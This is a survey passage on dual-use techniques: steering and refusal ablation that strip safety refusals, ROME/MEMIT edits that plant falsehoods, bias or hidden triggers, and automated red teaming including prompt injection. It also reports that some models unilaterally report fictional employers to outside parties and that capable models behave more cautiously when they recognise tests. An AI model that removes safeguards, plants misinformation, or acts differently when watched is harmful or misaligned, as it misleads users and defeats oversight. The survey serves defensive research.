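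Correlation this strong suggests an easy repair, which is to remove the overlap before steering:

v* = v − (v · r)r

In the toy example, v* is (0, 0.8), and adding any multiple of it leaves the refusal component unchanged. In the real models, the repair removed only about 15% to 25% of the effect on attacks, and less in the smallest model. So overlap with the refusal direction predicts most of the differences between vectors but causes only a modest part of the damage.

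*The Rogue Scalpel* provides similar evidence. Its 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of just 0.027 with a known refusal direction, or almost no overlap. The two papers tested different kinds of vectors, so they don't contradict each other, but overlap with a single refusal direction cannot fully explain the results. Part of the explanation may be that refusal depends on more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions that each control safety refusals about equally well, so a vector can be at right angles to one and still push against another. Li and colleagues add that later layers may also rebuild what the repair removed.

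Li and Kasneci tried a better repair. They used an optimisation procedure to find, for each vector, the one direction whose removal best restored refusal, with limits on how much the intended effect could change and how many innocent requests the model could refuse. Averaged over three traits and seven kinds of test, harmful requests succeeded this often:

| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Refusal direction removed from vector | Learned direction removed from vector |
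|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the repaired vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. Steering therefore need not reduce safety much if the developer knows about the problem and fixes it.

### The five questions applied to steering

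Steering a model toward harm is about as easy as steering it away, since reversing a vector only requires changing its sign. In some ways misuse is easier. Steering Llama 3.1 8B in a random direction got past refusal on nearly one in twenty harmful requests. Protective steering also has to preserve the model's capabilities and other safeguards, while an attacker can ignore these requirements. But random steering is not enough for an attacker who needs reliable answers to particular requests.

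The user needs access to the model's activations, which for most people means using an open-weight model. Making a steering vector then takes only two sets of texts, which a program can write from a description, and some averaging. A published vector may also be of some use on other models. When Sadeghi and Becker translated directions from one model to another, detectors kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, though steering vectors usually kept less of their effect. Users can't steer a hosted model unless the host offers steering as a service, in which case they don't need the weights. Korznikov and colleagues needed only the ability to steer a model and read its replies to produce a vector that weakened refusal on many kinds of request.

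Misuse of steering is easier to detect when a company hosts the model than when it runs on a private machine. A host can record, test and withdraw the vectors its customers apply, and the model returns to normal as soon as the steering stops. No outsider sees what a user does on a private machine. Inspecting the weights will not reveal steering in either case, because steering does not change them. Accidents are easier to deal with than misuse. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers test the steered model as well as the original before release, and test again whenever they change the vector or its strength.

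Delaying activation steering as a whole would achieve little, because the method is public, simple and already in use. But a company can still hold back a new steering service until it has tested the features on a wide range of harmful requests, and a developer who wants to use steering to get tidier JSON loses little by spending a week on safety tests first.

Steering adds little to what an attacker who holds the weights can do, because they can already fine-tune the safeguards away or remove the refusal direction altogether. It adds more on a hosted service, where customers would otherwise have only text to work with. This comparison with other methods of attack does not apply to accidents, such as when a developer steers a model to improve its formatting and unintentionally weakens refusal. Other people can then exploit the weakness without any tool of their own.

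## Refusal ablation

Steering sometimes weakens refusal by accident, but refusal ablation does so deliberately, by deleting a direction that refusal depends on. The technique came out of basic research in early 2024, when a group in a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers wanted to know what happens inside a chat model as it refuses a request.

### What makes a model refuse

The group first looked for a *circuit*, a set of network components that together produce a behaviour. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post that previewed their results, they recall finding the rough outlines of a refusal circuit but struggling to learn much from it. So they tried a coarser hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful requests all produce the same signal in the activations and that the model refuses whenever this signal is strong. If so, erasing the signal should stop the model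 from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested both predictions on 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They found the direction as in steering, by taking the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless instructions. Then they erased it while the models answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, in ten categories from fraud to disinformation. They checked the answers for stock phrases of refusal. A model can avoid these phrases without saying anything dangerous, so they also had a separate safety model judge whether each answer was harmful. With the direction erased, the models largely stopped refusing.

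In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction, at its average strength on harmful instructions, while the models read 128 harmless ones. The models began to refuse these too. Both tests were needed, because erasing the direction could have stopped refusals even if it were only one of several necessary links, and adding it could have caused refusals even if the models had other ways of refusing.

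The researchers used the name "refusal direction" for convenience and did not claim to know what the direction represents. They said it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret.

### Projection

Erasing a direction means subtracting exactly as much of it as is there, an operation called *projection*. For a direction r of length 1,

h' = h − r(r · h)

The steering example used the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a token with h = (3, 1), whose component along that direction was 2.6. If r is that same direction, the formula subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and gives h' = (1.44, −1.08). The new component is

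0.6 × 1.44 + 0.8 × (−1.08) = 0

Steering with α = −2 left this token at 0.6 and would move a token that starts at 1 to −1. Projection brings both to 0 without requiring a choice of strength. It also doesn't change tokens without the signal, which helps explain why a model's answers to ordinary questions change so little.

Anyone who holds the weights can make the change permanent by editing them. The activations are a running total of the outputs from each part of the network, and the weights determine what each part can add. If the edited weights prevent every part from adding anything along r, the component along r stays at 0 without further intervention. The altered model then runs like any other, and people who receive a copy can use it without knowing how the alteration works.

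### How shallow refusal training was

The main scientific lesson of the 2024 paper was that refusal, which developers had worked hard to train into these models, depended heavily on one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Later work helps to explain why.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3 through training using the copies its developer publishes from many points along the way. The model's representation of moral content had almost settled by the end of pre-training, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, and later training rotated it once without rebuilding it. By contrast, the closest match to a refusal direction in the base model had a similarity of only 0.155 to the one in the finished chat model. That is above chance, but it suggests that post-training built most of the refusal mechanism from scratch.

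When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its score on moral judgement changed by only two percentage points. The low initial refusal rate made this a fairly easy test of removal. More interestingly, a model can lose its refusals and still judge right and wrong about as well as before, but that judgement no longer keeps it from answering.

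### The decision to publish

The group knew that they had found a new way to strip a model of its safeguards, but they argued in the post that publishing it would add no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that a little fine-tuning on malicious examples cheaply undoes safety training, and the developers of every model the group tested had also released a base version without that training. The group admitted that their method was simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning. According to the paper, stripping a model with 70 billion weights costs less than $5 of computing, while fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 70B had cost about $200.

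They also hoped that evidence that safeguards were brittle would inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models and push researchers to find sturdier methods of safety training.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later revisited this reasoning in a comment on the post. He had thought publication was clearly fine because anyone who really wanted a stripped model would fine-tune one, and one such person could supply everybody else. He now says he was wrong about demand. Hobbyists adopted the method on a large scale. He guesses this was because it was easier than fine-tuning and other people wrote good tools and tutorials for it. He still believes that stripped models would have been available without the paper. He thinks the paper probably made people more aware of how fragile the safeguards were, but he doesn't know whether anything changed as a result.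 He thinks the effect on research outweighs the rest, and reports that the paper inspired at least some work in every frontier laboratory.

Nanda is judging his own project, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But his correction shows a weakness in the original argument, which focused on determined attackers who could readily use fine-tuning instead. It hardly considered people who would remove a model's refusals only if it took little effort. The point about base models was even weaker, because a base model has not learned to follow instructions well and makes a poor assistant, while a chat model with its refusals removed keeps its instruction training.

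### More than one direction

The title of the 2024 paper attributes refusal to a single direction, but researchers have since found several. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cone-shaped regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. They also found directions that operate independently of one another.

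The toy example shows how one refusal direction could survive the removal of another. Suppose a second refusal direction, (0.8, −0.6), lies at right angles to r. The token's component along it is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. After projection, h' is (1.44, −1.08), and the component is still 0.8 × 1.44 + 0.6 × 1.08 = 1.8. In a real model, a right angle does not guarantee that the second direction is unaffected, because later layers mix the numbers together. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also tested whether removing one direction changes how strongly the other appears in later layers.

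Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete requests, and requests for something the model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, and removing one direction often left the other kinds of refusal working. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for any single kind made the model comply with at most about one in seven of the harmful requests it had previously refused. In Qwen 7B, the share ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the direction.

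Yet when Joad and colleagues added the directions instead of removing them, all 11 had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether it was a legal disclaimer or a terse expression of confusion. They traced this to a core of features that the different kinds of refusal share. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise reports that refusals of dangerous requests and refusals for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction. So the 2024 result was more incomplete than wrong. Arditi and colleagues had averaged over many kinds of harmful request, and such an average mostly keeps what the requests have in common.

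Refusal is harder to ablate in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four of these models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers that followed different ones, so the reasoning helped determine whether the model refused. Ablation made all four models comply more often, but less reliably than it does in ordinary chat models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared several newer models with their predecessors and found that the newer ones were not consistently harder to ablate.

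### Recognising harm without refusing

The 2024 group had left open whether their direction represented refusal or harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies a second direction, for harmfulness, and tests how the two differ. The researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same steering makes a model refuse the request when it isn't asked about harm. The refusal direction therefore seems to represent the decision to refuse more than the judgement that a request is harmful.

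A model's internal signal of harmfulness is also more robust than its refusal signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Some defences use this robustness, and *HARC* (2026) describes one that trains a model so that the two signals move together.

The separation matters most when a model can act. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without tools that could carry them out. Refusal rates were between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 94% to 10%, while Gemma 4 12B's, which changed least, fell from 94% to 78%. Part of the drop appeared when the models could see the tools but were told to reply in ordinary prose.

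Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect harm from the models' activations both in conversation and with tools, but with tools the signal had to be much stronger before a model refused. When they gradually removed the refusal direction, on requests that a model had refused in both settings, the model stopped refusing with tools first. They call this result suggestive because a direction may fit one setting better than the other, but attacks that altered the requests produced the same order in the seven models they tested that way. They had to score the two settings by different methods, which may explain some of the gap in refusal rates, and they switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could. Still, a developer who fine-tunes or steers a model and then tests its refusals only in conversation could easily miss damage that appears once the model has tools.

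### What ablation does not do

Ablation adds no knowledge, so how much harm a stripped model makes possible depends on what the original could do.

Ablation also removes more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that it changed scores little on most tests of ability but lowered them on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues measured a drop of 3 to 8 points on that test in seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Ablating a more precisely chosen direction made the drop about 40% smaller on average, so some of the damage comes from deleting more than refusal. The losses are larger in reasoning models, where Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value.

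Some users have a good reason to accept such costs. A model that refuses to discuss violence, or tones it down, is of limited use to a criminal court. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes a model that researchers ablated for this work. The model no longer refused any of the safe requests in a standard test of excessive caution, and the share of its case summaries that glossed over details of the offence fell from 12.3% to 3.7%. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions changed by at most one point, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points. It also complied with 55.5% of harmful requests, up from 14.5%. That would be reckless in a public chatbot, but a court might tolerate it in a closed system for its own staff.

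Ablation can also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had a Gemma model and a Qwen model predict whether each of 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. An ablated version of each model made the same predictions from the same evidence, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused the task, yet the ablated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own predictions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen. No version showed any skill at picking shares.

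Both ablated models came from the same maker, so the changes may partly result from that maker's procedure. Fafuła also discarded one complete set of results because an ablated copy came with an outdated file for formatting its input, which garbled the instructions. Someone who downloads an ablated model may get changes beyond the loss of refusals, and a test of general knowledge would not reveal most of them.

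### The five questions applied to ablation

The refusal direction is easier to misuse than to use for protection. Adding it should in principle make a model safer, but when Joad and colleagues added enough to make their models refuse nearly all harmful requests, the models also refused nearly all harmless ones. Removing the direction leaves a model that still works. Ablation also has legitimate uses, as the courts show, and developers can use it to find out what a model would do without its safeguards.

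To remove a model's refusals, a user needs its weights, two sets of requests and a few dollars' worth of computing. Someone who downloads a model already altered this way needs only a machine that can run it.

Ablation leaves more evidence than steering does because it changes the model's weights. But only someone with both the original and altered weights can compare them, and a person who misuses a stripped model in private has no reason to show it to anyone. Developers cannot restore refusal to copies on other people's machines. Organisations that ablate a model for a legitimate purpose, though, can test it on their own task first and keep the original in case they need to go back.

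Delaying publication in 2024 might have given developers time to train more robust refusal, though they had less reason to try before anyone had shown how weak it was. The delay might also have been short. Nanda considered it standard wisdom at the time that most concepts correspond to a single direction, so another group could well have found the one for refusal. The basic method has now been public for more than two years, and withholding it now would protect nobody. Whether to publish a refinement that makes ablation more thorough, or less damaging to the model, is a separate decision, because defenders still benefit from the method's current side effects and from reasoning models' partial resistance to it.

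Attackers who hold a model's weights can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so for the capable ones, ablation saves some money and effort but makes little possible that wasn't already. It makes more difference to people who would never have trained a model themselves, although many of them could have downloaded one that somebody else had fine-tuned. This holds only while fine-tuning remains easy. If developers learn to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning but not ablation, ablation will give attackers much more than it does now for the same few dollars of computing.

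## Model editing

Model editing is meant to change individual facts a model has learned, such as which city the Space Needle is in, whereas refusal ablation changes how the model answers a whole class of requests. A model learns these facts in training and stores them in its weights, and they may be wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a few facts is expensive, so researchers looked for where a fact is stored and how to change it there.

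### Where a model keeps a fact

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens, and a *feed-forward network* processes each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that the feed-forward network works like a memory of paired keys and values. Each key matches a pattern in the text, and its value makes certain words more likely to come next.

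Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for key-value stores of facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 1,000 factual statements. They first ran the model normally, then added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored one activation at a time from the normal run. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, and the feed-forward networks accounted for much more of the effect than attention did. The team concluded that the key is the model's encoding of the subject, and the value is what the model recalls about it.

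### Rewriting one association

Their editing method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats part of a feed-forward network as a matrix W that turns a key k into the value Wk. To make k return a new value v, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the wanted output and the current one. C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. If C is the identity matrix and k has length 1, the formula shrinks to

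Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose that k = (1, 0) should return (0, 1). It now returns (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). Multiplying the gap by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding that to W gives

Ŵ = rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is at right angles to k. The output does change for keys in between. For example, (0.6, 0.8) used to return itself and now returns (0, 1.4). In a real model, this effect is useful when a reworded question produces a slightly different key, but it causes errors when the key belongs to another subject.

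On a standard test of 10,000 statements, ROME raised the share of wanted answers from GPT-2 XL from 22.2% to 99.8%, but it edits only one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads many edits over several middle layers. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new associations, so the new ones need not be exact. If the toy matrix gave the old and new values of k equal weight, k would return the halfway point, (0.5, 0.5). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT produced 96.7% of the wanted answers. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, produced 21.0%, fewer than the unedited model.

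### Correcting and removing knowledge

The main protective use of model editing is to correct errors and replace outdated facts. Developers can also use it to remove information. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions removing sensitive data as a beneficial use, and in principle the same approach could remove dangerous technical knowledge.

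Removing knowledge from a model is harder than correcting it. ROME changes what the model recalls when it reads a particular subject. A question that asks for the same fact in reverse names a different subject, so it uses a different key from the one the edit targets. Dangerous knowledge also consists of many connected facts, and the developer would have to find and edit every way the model can recall them. Developers can avoid that search by keeping the material out of the training data.

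### Inserting falsehoods and bias

The formula does not depend on whether v is true. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used this to insert falsehoods into five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Some were commonsense claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips, and others used rare specialist terms. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions about the commonsense claims and 52% of those about the specialist claims. In the other four models the gap was smaller or reversed. The difference was clearer when the question used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. The models then repeated the commonsense falsehoods 23% to 72% of the time and the specialist ones 6% to 29% of the time.

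Chen and colleagues also inserted single biased sentences, and one about gender made Llama 3 8B's answers more biased about race, religion and sexual orientation too. Yet ROME edits that inserted falsehoods or bias lowered the model's average scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.3 percentage points. Edits that corrected errors lowered one score by 2.5 points, so the scores could not be used to tell a harmful edit from a helpful one.

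In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) tested 1,025 false biomedical facts, which they inserted by changing about 1% of a model's weights. The edited model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. In a separate test on questions from the United States medical licensing exam, an edited Llama 3 8B gave a different answer from the original 36% of the time, though some of the changed answers may not have been the planted ones. Editing can also weaken safeguards. The same method raised the success rate of a set of harmful requests from 2% to 58%. Other researchers have used editing to plant hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular signal.

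Editing can also change a model's disposition. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) edited nine open-weight models to choose either the considerate or the harmful action in written moral scenarios. Changes to the weights worked well in both directions, and a single edit also shifted a model's moral judgements in other scenarios. The models only answered questions about what they would do, so the experiment does not show how an edited agent would behave with real tools. The researchers had no access to the weights of 20 proprietary models, so they put the new behaviour in the prompt instead. Newer models generally resisted the harmful versions better.

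*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, had the most mixed results. It found that ROME edits took hold 87% to 99% of the time in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. But when a question required the models to use the false fact as one step in a longer chain of reasoning, they reached the answer that followed from it only 18% to 24% of the time, compared with 16% to 22% before the edit. For example, an edited model might say that a person is a citizen of another country but, when asked who leads that person's country, still name the old country's head of state.

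Mao and colleagues also report that general test scores barely changed. Their figures for biased and unsafe edits are identical to those already published by Chen and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, even in the standard deviations, so they are not independent confirmation. By contrast, on Mao and colleagues' own measure of side effects, only 41% to 50% of the answers that should have stayed the same did so after ROME edits. A general test can miss these changes if it includes too few questions about the facts an edit disturbs.

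The same three models reasoned more reliably from realistic updates, such as a change of office-holder, than from outright contradictions of fact. They reached the answer implied by the update in 44% to 50% of cases. Mao and colleagues think plausible changes are easier for a model to absorb, which would help someone trying to plant believable falsehoods. But these questions also required fewer reasoning steps, which may explain part of the difference.

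### How deep an edit goes

The chain-of-reasoning results suggest that an edit often changes an answer without changing much else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Believe It or Not*, which tested whether inserted facts generalise to related contexts as genuine knowledge does. Direct edits to a model's mechanisms failed, but training on many AI-written documents that took the new fact for granted often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

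Some of the high success rates also come from lenient tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) examined a common test that gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer while it produces the rest, so one mistake cannot lead to another. When the models had to write the whole answer themselves, every editing method did worse, and the weak methods lost the most. Chen and colleagues scored the content of whole responses, which may be one reason ROME did worse in their tests than in the original paper.

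Damage accumulates when a developer makes many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated edits with ROME or MEMIT increasingly affected neighbouring facts and erased earlier edits, though MEMIT erased almost three times fewer of them. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reported that even a few dozen edits can weaken a model's safety, and concluded that the existing methods were impractical for production. Some single ROME edits had also made a model collapse at once, but this problem was easy to fix because it came from irregularities in the code, as Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) showed in *Rebuilding ROME*.

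The limits of current editing methods hinder defenders more than attackers. A developer correcting thousands of outdated facts needs each edit to update whatever depends on that fact and leave everything else unchanged. An attacker who wants a model to recommend the wrong drug may need to change only one answer. Better methods would help both. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which proposes a way to make new facts usable in reasoning, warns that others could use such methods to insert misinformation.

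### Finding and reversing edits

Anyone who has the original weights can find an edit by subtracting them from the edited weights. In the toy example, the difference between the two matrices has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both are multiples of k, so the difference shows which key the editor changed. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that an investigator can identify the subject of a real ROME update in much the same way, once the calculation allows for C. The investigator compares the update with the keys of candidate subjects to see which one fits. The paper reasonably treats this as an attack, since if a developer edits a model to remove something sensitive, a person with both versions may be able to work out what it was.

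Subtraction works less well on a model that has also been fine-tuned, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network and hide a small edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore tried to recover edits without the original weights. For each of four models, the researchers made 600 edits and trained one layer to output the inserted answer when the edited matrix was in place. On new ROME edits, the output was correct 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. This gives an investigator only the inserted answer, not the full false statement, but it narrows the search considerably.

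To reverse an edit, they split the edited matrix into simple pieces and ordered them by size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a column u times a row v, and σ sets its size. A ROME edit has to be strong enough to override what the model learned in training, so much of it tends to end up in the largest pieces. Youssef and colleagues removed the 15 largest and checked whether the model's next token was the original one again:

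| Model | Original output restored | Inserted answer remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 25% |

The method needs no information about the edit, and the repaired Llama 3 did about as well as the edited one on six language tests. But the method worked best on the oldest model, and these figures are for single edits. Removing the largest pieces of a matrix can also help show whether it contains an edit, because doing so changes an edited model's output more than an unedited one's. That difference was also smaller in Llama 3 than in GPT-J.

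Detectors that use a model's outputs and activations have also generalised poorly to editing methods absent from their training. Mao and colleagues trained one that accurately recognised ROME and MEMIT edits, but an attacker can choose a different method. A clean result therefore shows only that the detector found no edits of the kinds it was trained to recognise.

### The five questions applied to editing

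Inserting a falsehood takes the same calculation as correcting one. Misuse is often easier, because an attacker may need only one wrong answer and doesn't care much about side effects that nobody notices.

Editing a model requires its weights, a statement of the new fact and a little computing power. Youssef and Zhao's position paper reports that MEMIT took less than three minutes to edit ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights. Unlike someone who ablates a model for private use, an attacker who wants to deceive others must also get them to use the edited model. The attacker might upload it under a name close to the original's, or advertise it as better at summarising news. Model-sharing platforms did not check such claims when the paper appeared. Likely victims include journalists and organisations that run open-weight models to protect their data, and their readers may never learn that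 a model was involved. For a hosted model, the main danger is an employee with access to the weights.

A victim is unlikely to notice the edit, because a planted falsehood looks like an ordinary mistake and general tests seldom reveal it. Anyone who kept a trusted copy of the original model can easily restore it, but without one the edit can be only partly undone. Undoing the edit also does not correct falsehoods that people have already read and believed.

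Delaying the release of model editing methods would now achieve little, because ROME and MEMIT have been public since 2022. Researchers can still decide how to release methods that make edits go deeper, and the test material that comes with them. Huang and colleagues said they would give their full benchmark only to vetted researchers, although they also state in the same paper that its code and data are publicly available.

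Attackers can fine-tune a model instead of editing it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning a single layer of Llama 3 8B planted commonsense falsehoods about as often as ROME did, and the fine-tuned falsehoods appeared more often than ROME's when the question used another name for the subject. Fine-tuning did much worse on two Mistral models, so ROME gave an attacker a real advantage there. Results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on invented documents is the better way to plant a falsehood that holds up under further questions. This takes more work than a single edit but requires no editing method.

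## Automated red teaming

Red teaming looks for faults a model already has, whereas steering, ablation and editing change the model. A *red team* attacks a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses before anyone else finds them. AI companies first paid people to do this, but the expense limited the number and variety of failures they found. Automated red teaming uses another model to search for failures.

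### The loop

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built the search from three parts: an attacking model that writes a test input x, a target model that gives an answer y, and a judge, usually a third model, that returns a score r(x, y) for how harmful the answer is. High-scoring inputs guide the next round.

Their target was a chatbot with 280 billion weights, and their judge was a smaller model that recognised offensive language. The attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacker to raise its average score, using much the same method as Ziegler and colleagues but rewarding harm on purpose. More than 40% of the new questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to exploit one weak spot repeatedly. OpenAI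 describes the same tendency in later systems, which often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

Some failures had a clear fix. For example, the researchers found 546 copies of the chatbot's joke about dyslexic people in the training data, and a developer could delete them before training the next version. Of the chatbot's replies to the same half-million questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training text.

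By 2024 there were many automated attackers, but most groups tested their own differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) compared 18 methods on 33 models, using a common list of 510 harmful behaviours. It measured the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs that produce the behaviour. Earlier rates were hardly comparable, because the length at which testers cut off the answers could change the rate by up to 30%. No method worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one method. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

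A high success rate shows that safeguards failed, but the answers may not have been dangerous. Mazeika and colleagues counted an attempt at the harmful task as a success even if, for example, the code was wrong. One of them also tried some of the tasks using Google and could do about half of a sample from two older test sets, but none of a sample of HarmBench tasks that came with detailed context.

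The team also used an automated attacker to train a more robust model with 7 billion weights. A strong attack succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gain was smaller for attacks that differed from the one used in training, so a developer who trains against one attacker can't assume the model will resist others.

### From attacks to audits

Later systems also look for faults that nobody has listed. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software in which an *auditor* model plays everyone the target model deals with. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a user who is entering a manic episode and wants support for reckless plans. The auditor writes the user's messages, invents the results of any tools the target tries to use, and adapts as the conversation goes on. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the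 auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else, and the target keeps no record of the abandoned branch. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as sycophancy. It also scores the audit itself, because an implausible scenario can make the result worthless.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) noted that Petri found problems in every model. Some models tried to report their fictional employer for putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm.

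Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181 scenarios. Newer models did better on most measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Part of the improvement may be illusory, because capable models often recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. More realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible auditor actions cut the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness by a median of 47.3%. However, the added realism also led some targets to overlook the opportunity to misbehave.

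Small differences in Petri's scores also need careful interpretation. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used 1,500 audits to test each of several versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on differently filtered data. The versions' average scores for concerning behaviour ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04. The audits covered 15 kinds of failure, and scores within each kind tended to be correlated, so each version's 1,500 audits were equivalent to far fewer independent tests.

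Anthropic has since given Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026). Anthropic says the new version can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. The new version also incorporates Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues built to measure how often a chosen behaviour occurs and how severe it is (*Bloom*, 2025). *ANCHOR* (2026) extends automated audits to agents that carry out tasks and to users with openly malicious aims. Existing auditors often refused to play such users or played them badly, which made the models being tested look safer than they were.

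In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) described GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. It specialises in *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red earns rewards for successful attacks, and the models that train alongside it earn rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. The HarmBench result suggests the gain could be smaller against unfamiliar attacks.

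### What can leak

An attacker might want a red-teaming programme's method, its software, the list of failures it has found and the model that does the attacking.

The method has been public since 2022 and doesn't depend on any particular flaw, so fixing a target model doesn't make it obsolete. The same is largely true of Petri and HarmBench, software that saves users from building a red-teaming loop themselves and can test a fixed model as easily as the original. Mazeika and colleagues released their code and data but removed details they thought could help someone do harm.

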